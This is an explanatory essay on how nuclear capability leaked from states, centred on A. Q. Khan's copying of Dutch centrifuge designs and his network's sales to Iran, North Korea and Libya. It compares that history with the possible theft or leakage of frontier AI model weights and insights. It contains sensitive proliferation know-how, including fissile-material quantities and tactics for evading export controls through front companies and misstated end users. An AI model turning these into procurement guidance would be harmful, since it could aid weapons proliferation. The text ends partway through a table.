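# Leakage of nuclear capability beyond its state holders, and whether frontier AI could leak the same way

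## What can leak from a nuclear state or an AI laboratory

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they had about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. Nine is a small number of owners for a technology from the 1940s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023 that virtually every other invention of that era has spread around the world. Yet bomb designs, machines, expertise and bomb-usable material have all left the control of states that meant to keep them.

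A few companies now hold the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of these models raise a similar worry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Whether a dangerous capability stays contained when only a few hold it depends a good deal on which part of the capability one means.

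### The parts of a nuclear capability

In *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Breivik and Toft (2007) divided bomb-making into five steps: producing the fissile material, testing it in experiments, designing the weapon on paper, building it, and detonating one to prove the design. They added that anyone who could skip some of these steps would gain a lot. Four things can save a recipient some of the work: a finished weapon, fissile material, the equipment that produces the material, and knowledge.

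Whoever obtains a finished weapon can skip all five steps, provided they can detonate it. But they have only one weapon, and obtaining it does not teach them how to make another.

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Friess, Kütt and colleagues noted in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every type of nuclear explosive needs it. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are variants of one element with different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, and only 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope bomb-makers want. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium with 3 to 5% U-235. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it by irradiating uranium in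 a reactor and then separating the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that their material stays in peaceful use, uses the term "significant quantity" for a dangerous amount. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 25 kg of U-235. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies report on US strategy, gave the uranium figure as 25 kg of HEU, but the 25 kg refers only to the U-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%.

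The significant quantity is not a minimum, although people often cite it as one. George Moore points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's higher figure is partly a budget decision, since adopting the lower one would require inspectors to visit about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money.

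The world's stocks are enormous compared with a single significant quantity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated, in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), that there were about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities. Most of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, but about 430 tonnes of the plutonium is not available for weapons. Much of that is civilian stock in Britain, France and Russia, and only 165 tonnes of it is under international safeguards or monitoring.

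The IAEA's planning figures give some idea of how much work a receiver of such material would still have to do. The agency estimates that turning HEU or plutonium already in metal form into finished metal components would take 7 to 10 days, while starting from uranium enriched below 20% would take 3 to 12 months. Both figures assume that the receiver has every necessary facility ready and tested and has already built the rest of the device, so they describe a well-prepared state rather than a criminal group with stolen material. They still show why inspectors care so much about the form of the material.

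Producing the material is the hardest step. The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Plants today usually use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas passes through hundreds or thousands of them in sequence.

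Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches the level of reactor fuel. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are U-235. To raise the share of U-235 to 4%, the level of reactor fuel, a plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. To reach 90%, it must remove only about 167 more. (Real plants also lose some U-235, so these figures only illustrate the proportions.) This is why the Council on Foreign Relations explainer *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* calls the last stretch relatively easier and quicker, and why a plant that makes reactor fuel for peaceful purposes brings its owner much closer to being able to make a bomb.

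Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, shows the same imbalance. The project had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84% of that went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* (2021), Matthew Bunn of Harvard put the share of effort that went into material at over 90%. Adding Brookings' entries for special operating materials and heavy water to those for Oak Ridge and Hanford gives roughly that figure.

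Production equipment is more valuable than a parcel of stolen material, at least to a state, because a working plant can keep producing after the parcel would have run out. The equipment is also difficult to control, because nearly all the main components of a centrifuge are dual-use goods, which serve civilian industry as well as weapons programmes. Breivik and Toft noted that specifications can reveal a buyer's real purpose, for instance when an order demands far finer tolerances than the stated use would need. Detecting this requires someone to check the order for such a mismatch.

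The remaining part is knowledge, which secrecy has done least to contain. Live Science's *Why It's So Hard to Make Nuclear Weapons* describes an exercise that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran to see whether newcomers could design a nuclear bomb. By 1967, three young physicists with no weapons experience had produced a credible design. Turning a design into a working bomb also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain through practice and cannot get from documents. Pakistan had centrifuge designs and bought components, but its enrichment plant at Kahuta still met technical difficulties "for which a solution could not be bought", in the words of Breivik and Toft.

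The same imbalance is sharper for groups without a state behind them. The National Academies judged that enrichment and reprocessing plants are beyond their reach, but that the expertise to make a crude device from HEU produced by someone else may not be. Bunn went further, judging that most governments and certain terrorist groups could build some sort of bomb if they had enough plutonium or HEU. No terrorist group has tested this judgement, but it explains where governments have put their effort. IAEA safeguards deal only with nuclear material, and export controls deal overwhelmingly with the technology for making it.

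The number of holders varies across the parts of a nuclear capability. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Twenty-two countries hold at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, by the National Academies' count. Far more firms than that must be able to make some component of a centrifuge, and nobody can count the people who understand in principle how a bomb works. Robichaud argues in *Asterisk* that the list of weapon states is short mainly because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb, under the influence of alliances, treaties and the threat of sanctions. If he is right, the small number of weapon states is little evidence that they kept their secrets well.

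### The parts of a frontier AI capability

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for RAND, a US research institute, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI models at the time of its development. Last year's frontier model may therefore be an ordinary one today. The counterparts to the nuclear weapon, material, equipment and knowledge are the model's weights, the algorithmic insights behind it, the chips, and access to its outputs, though the two lists do not match item by item.

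A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Nevo and colleagues call the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of all its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo put the cost at an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

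A thief who obtained the weights would avoid both that expense and the research. He could also remove many of the safeguards, because, as *AI Security Priorities* explains, they reside in the weights themselves, and pass the unrestricted model to others. Protections that the developer runs on its own servers, such as monitoring customers' requests, would not apply to a copy running elsewhere. The biological safeguards described above can therefore work only while they remain attached to the model.

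It is less clear how long the gain would last. According to the same agenda, a successful theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That seems plausible if the thief has the chips and skilled staff to build on what he took. If he can only run the stolen model, his gain shrinks as the developer trains the next one.

Algorithmic insights are a developer's unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model better or more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, describes them as techniques, methods and design know-how. To show their value, it cites the fall in the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a model trained with $100 million of computing would cost about $12.5 million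 two years later if chip prices stayed the same. Published research accounts for some of this fall, so the figure overstates what a thief would gain from secrets alone. But a competitor who learned the unpublished part could train a comparable model with fewer chips and, unlike someone who stole only the weights, could use that knowledge to train the next model. Some of this knowledge is tacit, like a centrifuge engineer's, and goes with employees when they leave.

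Chips are the production equipment. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised processors in data centres. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in these centres, betting that computing power will continue to matter. Robichaud thought computing power was the likeliest counterpart to HEU and plutonium, as a scarce ingredient that could be controlled, because inspectors could find and observe large server clusters. He also recognised that it is hard to tell from outside whether a cluster is being used for harm or good, so chips are dual-use goods. His comparison leaves out the halving of computing needs, which means that scarce chips may hold back someone trying to reach the frontier but do much less to stop someone content with the capabilities that were at the frontier two or three years ago.

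AI developers sell access to their models' outputs, which has no good nuclear counterpart. Customers can use a model under the developer's safeguards without possessing it. However, they may acquire part of its capability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, without obtaining the weights.

### Four ways out

Leakage occurs when a closely held capability, or part of it, passes to people its holder did not authorise. The clearest case is theft by an outsider. Stealing material from a nuclear site requires someone to break in and reach it in person, while an intruder may steal model weights over a network from another country. RAND ranks security for model weights in five levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

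Fences and guards do much less against theft by insiders, who are allowed past them. Against insiders, the National Academies recommend keeping exact accounts of the material, so that losses are noticed, and having staff who speak up about suspicious behaviour. Among 46 countries and Taiwan with nuclear facilities, 25 have no rule requiring staff to report such behaviour, according to a 2023 Nuclear Threat Initiative index that the Academies cite. In an AI company, the insider might be an engineer who copies files or a researcher who changes employers and remembers what he worked on. The law treats these two cases very differently, though the new employer may learn much the same things from both.

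Sale by someone in authority is a separate problem, because that person can order subordinates to help. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory and sold its technology abroad, said in his 2004 confession that his subordinates had acted on his instructions (text in Breivik and Toft). The staff who might have raised the alarm were carrying out what looked like official business. An AI company's executives could in principle sell model weights or insights in the same way.

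Finally, the holder may transfer a capability deliberately. This is not strictly leakage, since the holder consents, but it can put the capability in the same hands. A deliberate transfer can also be hard to tell from a private sale. Khan denied that any official had authorised him, and his government agreed, but it kept foreign investigators from questioning him directly, which led Breivik and Toft to ask whether Pakistan wanted the full truth known. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its nuclear-armed members to share weapons technology, but it also promotes cooperation on civilian nuclear power, which uses some of the same plants and skills as weapons work.

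Deliberate transfers of AI capability are often public. A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights. Publication makes the model available even to people to whom the developer would never have sold access.

Some parts leak more easily in one way than another. An enrichment plant is too large to steal whole, but its components can be bought through orders that resemble ordinary trade, as can AI chips. Fissile material is compact enough for a worker to pocket a little at a time. Model weights could leak in any of the four ways, and copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner would find nothing missing.

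## How A. Q. Khan took centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, learned about centrifuges as an employee. He moved from Pakistan to Europe in 1961, studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and finished a doctorate in metallurgy in 1972. That May he joined the Physical Dynamic Research Laboratory (FDO) in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor of Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for their power stations. Khan worked on strengthening the centrifuges' metal parts so that the centrifuges could spin faster.

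Khan probably did not take the job to spy. Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him, and his thesis supervisor had recommended him because he had the right skills. The motive seems to have come later. India had defeated Pakistan in the war of December 1971, and in May 1974 it tested its first nuclear device. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Officials in Pakistan told him to go back to the Netherlands and collect what he could, according to *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk by the BBC journalist Gordon Corera (2006) on his book about Khan. Khan's neighbours later recalled cars with diplomatic plates outside his house in the spring of 1974. If they had the date right, he may have been in touch with officials before he wrote to Bhutto.

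### What his job let him see

FDO obtained a limited security clearance for Khan on the grounds that he had lived in Europe for years and had a Dutch wife. She was in fact a South African with a British passport. In a January 2006 debate on the case, the interior minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the Dutch authorities had also asked the Belgian security service about Khan, and that it had nothing to report.

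Khan's clearance did not cover Urenco's enrichment plant at Almelo, but he visited it within a week of starting work, and his employers let him return many times. The plant had strict rules, but Breivik and Toft say the staff were relaxed about them, and nobody seems to have kept Khan out of the more secret areas once he was inside. Other outsiders also benefited from lax security. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch chronology of nuclear energy, it emerged in 1987 that two Czechoslovak trainees might have had access to all of FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968.

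Tighter limits on what Khan could see after he was hired would have been more useful than better vetting in 1972. He apparently had nothing to hide at the time, so better vetting might not have kept him out. In late 1974, after he had written to Bhutto, the Almelo plant gave him German technical documents to translate and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. The documents described two German centrifuge designs, the G-1 and the G-2. The G-2 was then Urenco's most advanced design.

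Khan also took classified reports home from FDO, according to a secret government report of July 1979 that a radio programme obtained and described in VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). FDO needed English versions of the reports, which explained how to manufacture centrifuge parts, and Khan offered his wife as a translator. The 1979 report concluded that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

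They were less certain about the 4M, a newer Dutch design, and wrote only that he could have seen the drawings. VPRO thought an appendix to the report settled the matter, because it lists translations of 4M reports among his assignments from 1975. The appendix shows that he handled secret papers on the 4M, but not that he had the whole design, and Breivik and Toft credit him with only some details. The government left the 4M out of the version of the report it gave parliament in 1980.

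### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, worked with Khan and became suspicious of him. He later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the fullest check of Veerman's story, accepts that in 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously, spoke to a director's secretary about a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing happened. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor, but only in general terms, because he knew the supervisor and Khan got on well.

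Veerman did not set out his suspicions in detail until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, at a meeting with the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service. Veerman later said he had warned his superiors while Khan was still there, but his memory was not always reliable. He recalled about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, while the BVD's file lists three with the service itself. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan just by taking Veerman seriously.

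In mid-1977 Veerman showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan, now in Pakistan, asked him for photographs of secret items. By Veerman's account, one director said the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, saying there was too little work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that his reports had probably contributed to his dismissal. The government expressed its regret in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the year after Veerman died. If a nuclear site depends on its staff to report suspicious colleagues, dismissing someone who does so is likely to deter others.

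Breivik and Toft report that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan in the early 1970s because he asked technical questions that had little to do with his work. In October 1975, after he had reportedly asked more such questions at a trade show in Switzerland, a security official at the economics ministry had FDO move him away from centrifuges. A brief inquiry found no grounds for further action. Khan kept his job, and on 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday. He resigned by letter, effective March 1976. The transfer had ended his access, but he still had whatever he had copied or learned in the previous three years.

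### What he took with him

According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan took copied blueprints of centrifuges and other components, and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. But the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints and had mostly reconstructed what he had seen. Brinkhorst argued that Khan could not have known every detail, since Khan kept asking for more.

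That argument is weak, because someone with an incomplete set of drawings would also have asked for more. Iran, which had bought from Khan, also provides some evidence that he had drawings. Corera recounts that Trevor Edwards, a British inspector who had worked at Urenco in the early 1970s, saw Iran's centrifuges after 2002 and found them identical to the old Urenco machines, down to the exact tolerances. Edwards was relying on a memory almost thirty years old, and Khan could have acquired drawings from someone else after leaving the Netherlands. Even so, it is hard to believe that Khan rebuilt a machine that precisely from memory.

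Nobody disputes that Khan knew the suppliers. Pakistan lacked the industry to make centrifuge parts, so a drawing alone would have been of limited use. But if Khan knew which firm made a part for Urenco, Pakistan could order it from that firm. As a metallurgist who had spent three years on these components, he could presumably also tell whether a delivered part was good enough. Brinkhorst explained that the Dutch government had held back the 1979 report because the names of suppliers and the descriptions of important parts added up to a kind of shopping list.

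### Buying the parts in Europe

Pakistan began seeking centrifuge parts before Khan left the Netherlands. In August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Purchases increased over the following years, many from Dutch companies Khan knew. Corera describes buyers who took Urenco drawings to businessmen's homes, asked the price of a part, and offered more. In his example, they might offer $1,500 for a part priced at $1,000. The extra money also gave the seller a reason to keep quiet.

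Most of this required no smuggling. The largest order that Breivik and Toft describe was for 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge. Two Dutch companies supplied them. The government asked the companies not to, but no export ban covered the tubes, and the companies decided the order was too big to turn down. Other firms across Europe made much the same choice.

Some suppliers may not have known what they were contributing to. Philips, which sold hundreds of cooling machines around the world every year, sold spare parts for such machines to a chemical company in Islamabad and assumed that the company would use them itself. The question of whether the company was a front arose only much later. Officials were slow to see the danger too. Brinkhorst said that until the early 1970s nobody had regarded centrifuges as a threat to non-proliferation, and Corera adds that people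 did not believe a developing country could master the technology.

The British authorities began to investigate after Pakistan's buyers placed an order in Britain for inverters with specifications that suited only enrichment centrifuges. Suppliers elsewhere started to insist on full IAEA supervision before delivery. The United States cut off economic and military aid in 1977 and again in 1979, then waived both cutoffs from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan as an ally during the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

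The Netherlands later adopted a "catch-all" rule that lets the government require a licence for goods that are on no control list, and refuse it, if there are signs of misuse. Such a rule would have given the government grounds to stop the rotor tubes, but a determined supplier could still have smuggled goods out. A Dutch court sentenced Henk Slebos, a businessman and friend of Khan's, to 12 months in prison in 1985 for illegal exports to the Pakistani programme. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, Khan was still placing orders worth millions of guilders in the Netherlands in 1998, mainly through Slebos.

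### The Dutch investigation and the CIA claim

The Dutch authorities did not investigate in earnest until 1979, after Pakistan's enrichment project had become known. In the version of its report published in February 1980, a working group of officials concluded that it could not prove Khan had taken secret data or passed them on, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him. Britain was annoyed that its Urenco partner had told it so late. In a written question (Hansard, 1980), a member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years. The prime minister replied that the Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing.

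In November 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of attempting to obtain secret centrifuge data and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the summons had gone to an address where he was not living. In June 1986 the prosecutors decided not to prosecute him again. In the 2006 debate, the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended that decision. He said the appeal court had not questioned the evidence, but Pakistan would never have extradited Khan, and nobody knew where to send a new summons.

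But Kernenergie in Nederland reports that Khan returned to the Netherlands at least three times with the Dutch government's approval, on humanitarian grounds, as well as in secret, and that the authorities detained and expelled him in December 1988. They evidently could have served him a summons then. The prosecutors also failed against FDO, which a court acquitted in November 1984. Its lawyer recalled that they had investigated the company for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly on holiday there.

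Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister when the prosecution ended, later gave a different explanation for why the Dutch held back in 1975 and 1986. He claimed that the CIA wanted to learn more about Khan's activities, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him as saying the Americans "preferred not to arrest the man but to let him go".

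Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites a *New York Times* report from December 2004, before Lubbers told the story, that the CIA had twice restrained the Dutch, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s. By the late 1970s Khan was already in Pakistan with whatever he had taken, so only a request in 1975 could have helped him get away.

Dutch ministers rejected the claim in the 2006 debate. Donner said the interview transcript showed Lubbers had only been speculating, and added that intelligence services did not usually confide in economics ministers. The interior minister said the security service knew of no American request to let Khan go. He acknowledged that it had been in contact with foreign services about Khan, but would not say whether the CIA was one of them. The US State Department declined to discuss the matter, according to Dawn's *US plays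 down A.Q. Khan report*.

These governments had obvious reasons to deny the story. But the CIA need not have been involved for Khan to avoid arrest in 1975, because Donner said that prosecutors had no firm evidence of a crime until 1979. The CIA may still have made a request in 1975, but nobody has produced a document that proves it. The court's file on Khan might have helped, but it has disappeared. Dawn reported that Anita Leeser, the judge who sentenced him, suspected the CIA was behind the disappearance too. The Dutch archive inspectors thought it more likely that the file had been destroyed under the normal rules, although nobody had recorded its destruction.

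### How much time the theft saved

Khan joined Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission in 1976 and quarrelled with it. By July he had his own laboratory, which reported separately from the commission and worked only on enrichment. Its plant was at Kahuta. The table combines dates from Laufer, from Breivik and Toft, and from the Nuclear Museum's short biography, *A. Q. Khan*.

| Step | Date | Time since Khan left FDO | Source |
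|---|---|---|---|
| First enrichment of uranium | April 1978 | a little over 2 years | Laufer |
| First highly enriched uranium | 1982 | 6 to 7 years | Nuclear Museum |
| Kahuta plant fully operational | 1984 | 8 to 9 years | Breivik and Toft |
| Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon | mid-1980s | about 10 years | Laufer |

The Dutch working group judged that Khan's knowledge had saved Pakistan considerable time in setting up a pilot plant, but did not estimate how much. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without him. The closest comparison is its attempt to make plutonium in the same years. That attempt depended on a reprocessing plant from a French company, and the plant was never finished after the United States pressured France. Pakistan then largely set plutonium aside until it completed a new reactor in 1998. The comparison is rough, but it suggests why the list of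 suppliers was so useful. The United States could block a single large plant by pressuring one government, whereas centrifuge parts came from dozens of firms in several countries.

The theft helped Pakistan only with producing the nuclear material for a bomb. The country's Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's rival, developed its first nuclear weapons. Laufer reports that in the early 1980s Khan acquired blueprints of a bomb that China had tested in 1966.

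Even on enrichment, six years or more passed between Khan's return and the first highly enriched uranium. Breivik and Toft attribute much of the delay to political pressure for quick results. Khan's engineers cut corners and then had to replace the machines that failed. Chinese technicians were also at the plant in the early 1980s. Nobody outside knows how much they contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the eventual success came from the stolen designs, Chinese help or the engineers' own practice. By the late 1980s the laboratory had moved to more advanced machines and was publishing papers about them, including details that Western governments wanted to keep secret. Khan wrote that he was publishing "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy".

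## How the Khan network sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) suggests that Khan's published papers may also have been advertising that showed possible customers what he could offer. Khan had found his first major customer, Iran, in 1987, about three years after the Kahuta plant became fully operational.

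### From buying to selling

Khan already had most of what he needed to become a seller. He had spare centrifuges because Pakistan was replacing its first model, the P-1, with the faster P-2, and he could order extra parts. Breivik and Toft report that in the mid-1980s Western intelligence services noticed him buying twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. They could not explain the excess because they assumed he was buying only for Pakistan.

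Many of Khan's suppliers and middlemen had already helped to equip Kahuta. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, had known Khan since their student days in Berlin, and Henk Slebos had met him at Delft. Most of the network's middlemen in the 1990s had been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan. One important newcomer was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers questioned him, Tahir took over his family's company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory.

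Khan ran that laboratory with little supervision. He could spend as he liked, use cargo planes, and move goods in and out of Pakistan without customs inspection. Pakistan presumably allowed this so that he could import parts in secret, but it was just as useful for exports.

Money was clearly one of Khan's motives. Albright and Hinderstein also cite pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Religious solidarity may have influenced the sales to Iran and Libya, but it cannot explain why he sold to North Korea.

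### Iran

Iran told inspectors that it turned to the black market in the mid-1980s, after most of its attempts to buy nuclear technology openly had failed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) gives the fullest account of what Iran then bought. Much of that account relies on Iran's own statements, which the agency checked against procurement records and interviews with members of the network.

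In 1987 a middleman gave the Iranians a one-page handwritten offer. According to IAEA (2006), it covered a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and equipment for casting uranium metal. Iran says it took only some drawings and parts of two centrifuges. But it also received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which is a step towards making a bomb. Iran says the sellers added that document without being asked.

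Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall* says the deal took place in a Dubai hotel room and that Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs. The news agency IPS reports that Iranian scientists first met the network in Zurich in July 1987, which may have been a different meeting. Tahir also described a payment of about $3 million, but for two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 or 1995. He said the Iranians brought the cash in two briefcases to an apartment where Khan stayed in Dubai. There may have been two payments of similar size, or someone may have attached the figure to the wrong deal.

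Iran's government knew what it was buying. The head of its atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the purchase in February 1987, and the prime minister endorsed it in March. But the programme began slowly. Iran says that only three researchers worked on centrifuges until 1993, and that they had trouble making the parts.

Iran and the network agreed a larger deal after 1993. Iran says the network made the first approach, but the IAEA could not confirm this. The agency established that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods that reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. A United Nations embargo in 1992 had interrupted Libya's purchase and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, so the network sold it to Iran.

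The second deal included about 500 P-1 machines, some of them retired from Pakistan's own plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimated in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that 500 such machines could produce only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb each year. Some of the parts were so poor that the network compensated Iran with a full set of P-2 drawings, handed over in Dubai in 1996. For a government that wanted to build its own machines, those drawings may have been worth more than the parts. Iran says it did nothing with the drawings until 2002.

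Khan's representatives also approached Iraq in October 1990, two months after it invaded Kuwait. UN inspectors later found an Iraqi intelligence memo recording an offer of bomb designs and help with enrichment. Iraqi nuclear officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample, which they said never came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer. Egypt and Syria reportedly received offers too but made no deal, although investigators were still checking this in 2006.

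### North Korea

Much less is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea, partly because the IAEA was not actively investigating them. Khan reportedly admitted in writing that he had supplied the country with discarded centrifuges, drawings and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. North Korea denied buying any of it. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, acknowledged in his 2006 memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone to North Korea.

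The size of the sale to North Korea is uncertain. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary by Daniel Salisbury for the British defence institute RUSI, puts it at about two dozen centrifuges, with measuring equipment, around the year 2000. Breivik and Toft cite an American intelligence source who claimed that North Korea had ordered components for 2,000. An order that large would have equipped a plant, rather than only giving North Korean engineers something to copy.

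How North Korea paid is also in dispute. Pakistan bought Nodong missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, and Western officials say Khan travelled there up to 13 times in that decade. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* notes that Pakistan's foreign currency reserves fell dangerously low in 1996, which has led many people to suspect that it traded centrifuges for the missiles. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid "with money". The analyst Christopher Clary also doubts the trade, arguing that Pakistan already had better Chinese missile technology by 1997 and would have had more use for North Korea's knowledge of plutonium reprocessing.

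A Pakistani investigation found large sums in the personal accounts of several scientists at Khan's laboratory. The government did not deny that the money could have come from North Korea, but said the scientists had acted as individuals. The money in personal accounts suggests a private sale, though it does not rule out a barter between the governments as well. Khan's laboratory also worked on missiles, so he had an official reason for his trips to North Korea in either case.

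### Libya

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell centrifuge technology. Libya declined, as the official thought the project required more skilled people and industry than the country had. After further meetings between 1989 and 1991, the two sides reached an agreement, and Libya received some drawings and components but no complete centrifuges. Libya felt it had overpaid, and the embargo then stopped the remaining deliveries.

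Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. Two P-2 machines arrived in September 2000. Libya then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculated that a plant of that size could make about 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about ten bombs. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to find or make about a million parts.

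The order also covered the plant's supporting equipment. Libya separately bought a workshop, Machine Shop 1001, to make its own centrifuge parts. The network supplied about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, after early discussions about 20 tonnes. If this was natural uranium, the 2 tonnes contained only about 10 kg of U-235, well under half of the IAEA's significant quantity. American intelligence officials believed it came from North Korea, because of traces on the outside of a container. Critics replied that the traces proved only where the container had been, and the IAEA still could not confirm the uranium's origin in 2008.

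In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The design appears to be the Chinese one that Khan had acquired in the early 1980s. Some of the pages were handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, and the note-takers had added rude remarks about the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, Khan's rival. The drawings covered nearly all of the weapon. Libya said it never tried to use them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had.

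American officials said the whole package earned Khan $100 million. George Tenet, then CIA director, recalled that when the Americans mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's 2008 report does not give a total.

### The division of labour

Khan could not fill the Libyan order from Pakistan's surplus, so the network had much of the equipment made elsewhere. The IAEA found that the know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged for companies in other countries to make the equipment. It named 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Spain, South Korea and Turkey. A workshop usually made only one kind of part and sent it to Dubai with papers that misstated the final user. There the network repacked the goods and sent them on to Libya.

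The table lists the main people outside Pakistan. Many of the descriptions come from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police, and he had reason to shift attention to others. The last column gives each person's status in February 2007, when Breivik and Toft finished their study.

| Place | Person | Reported role | Position in February 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
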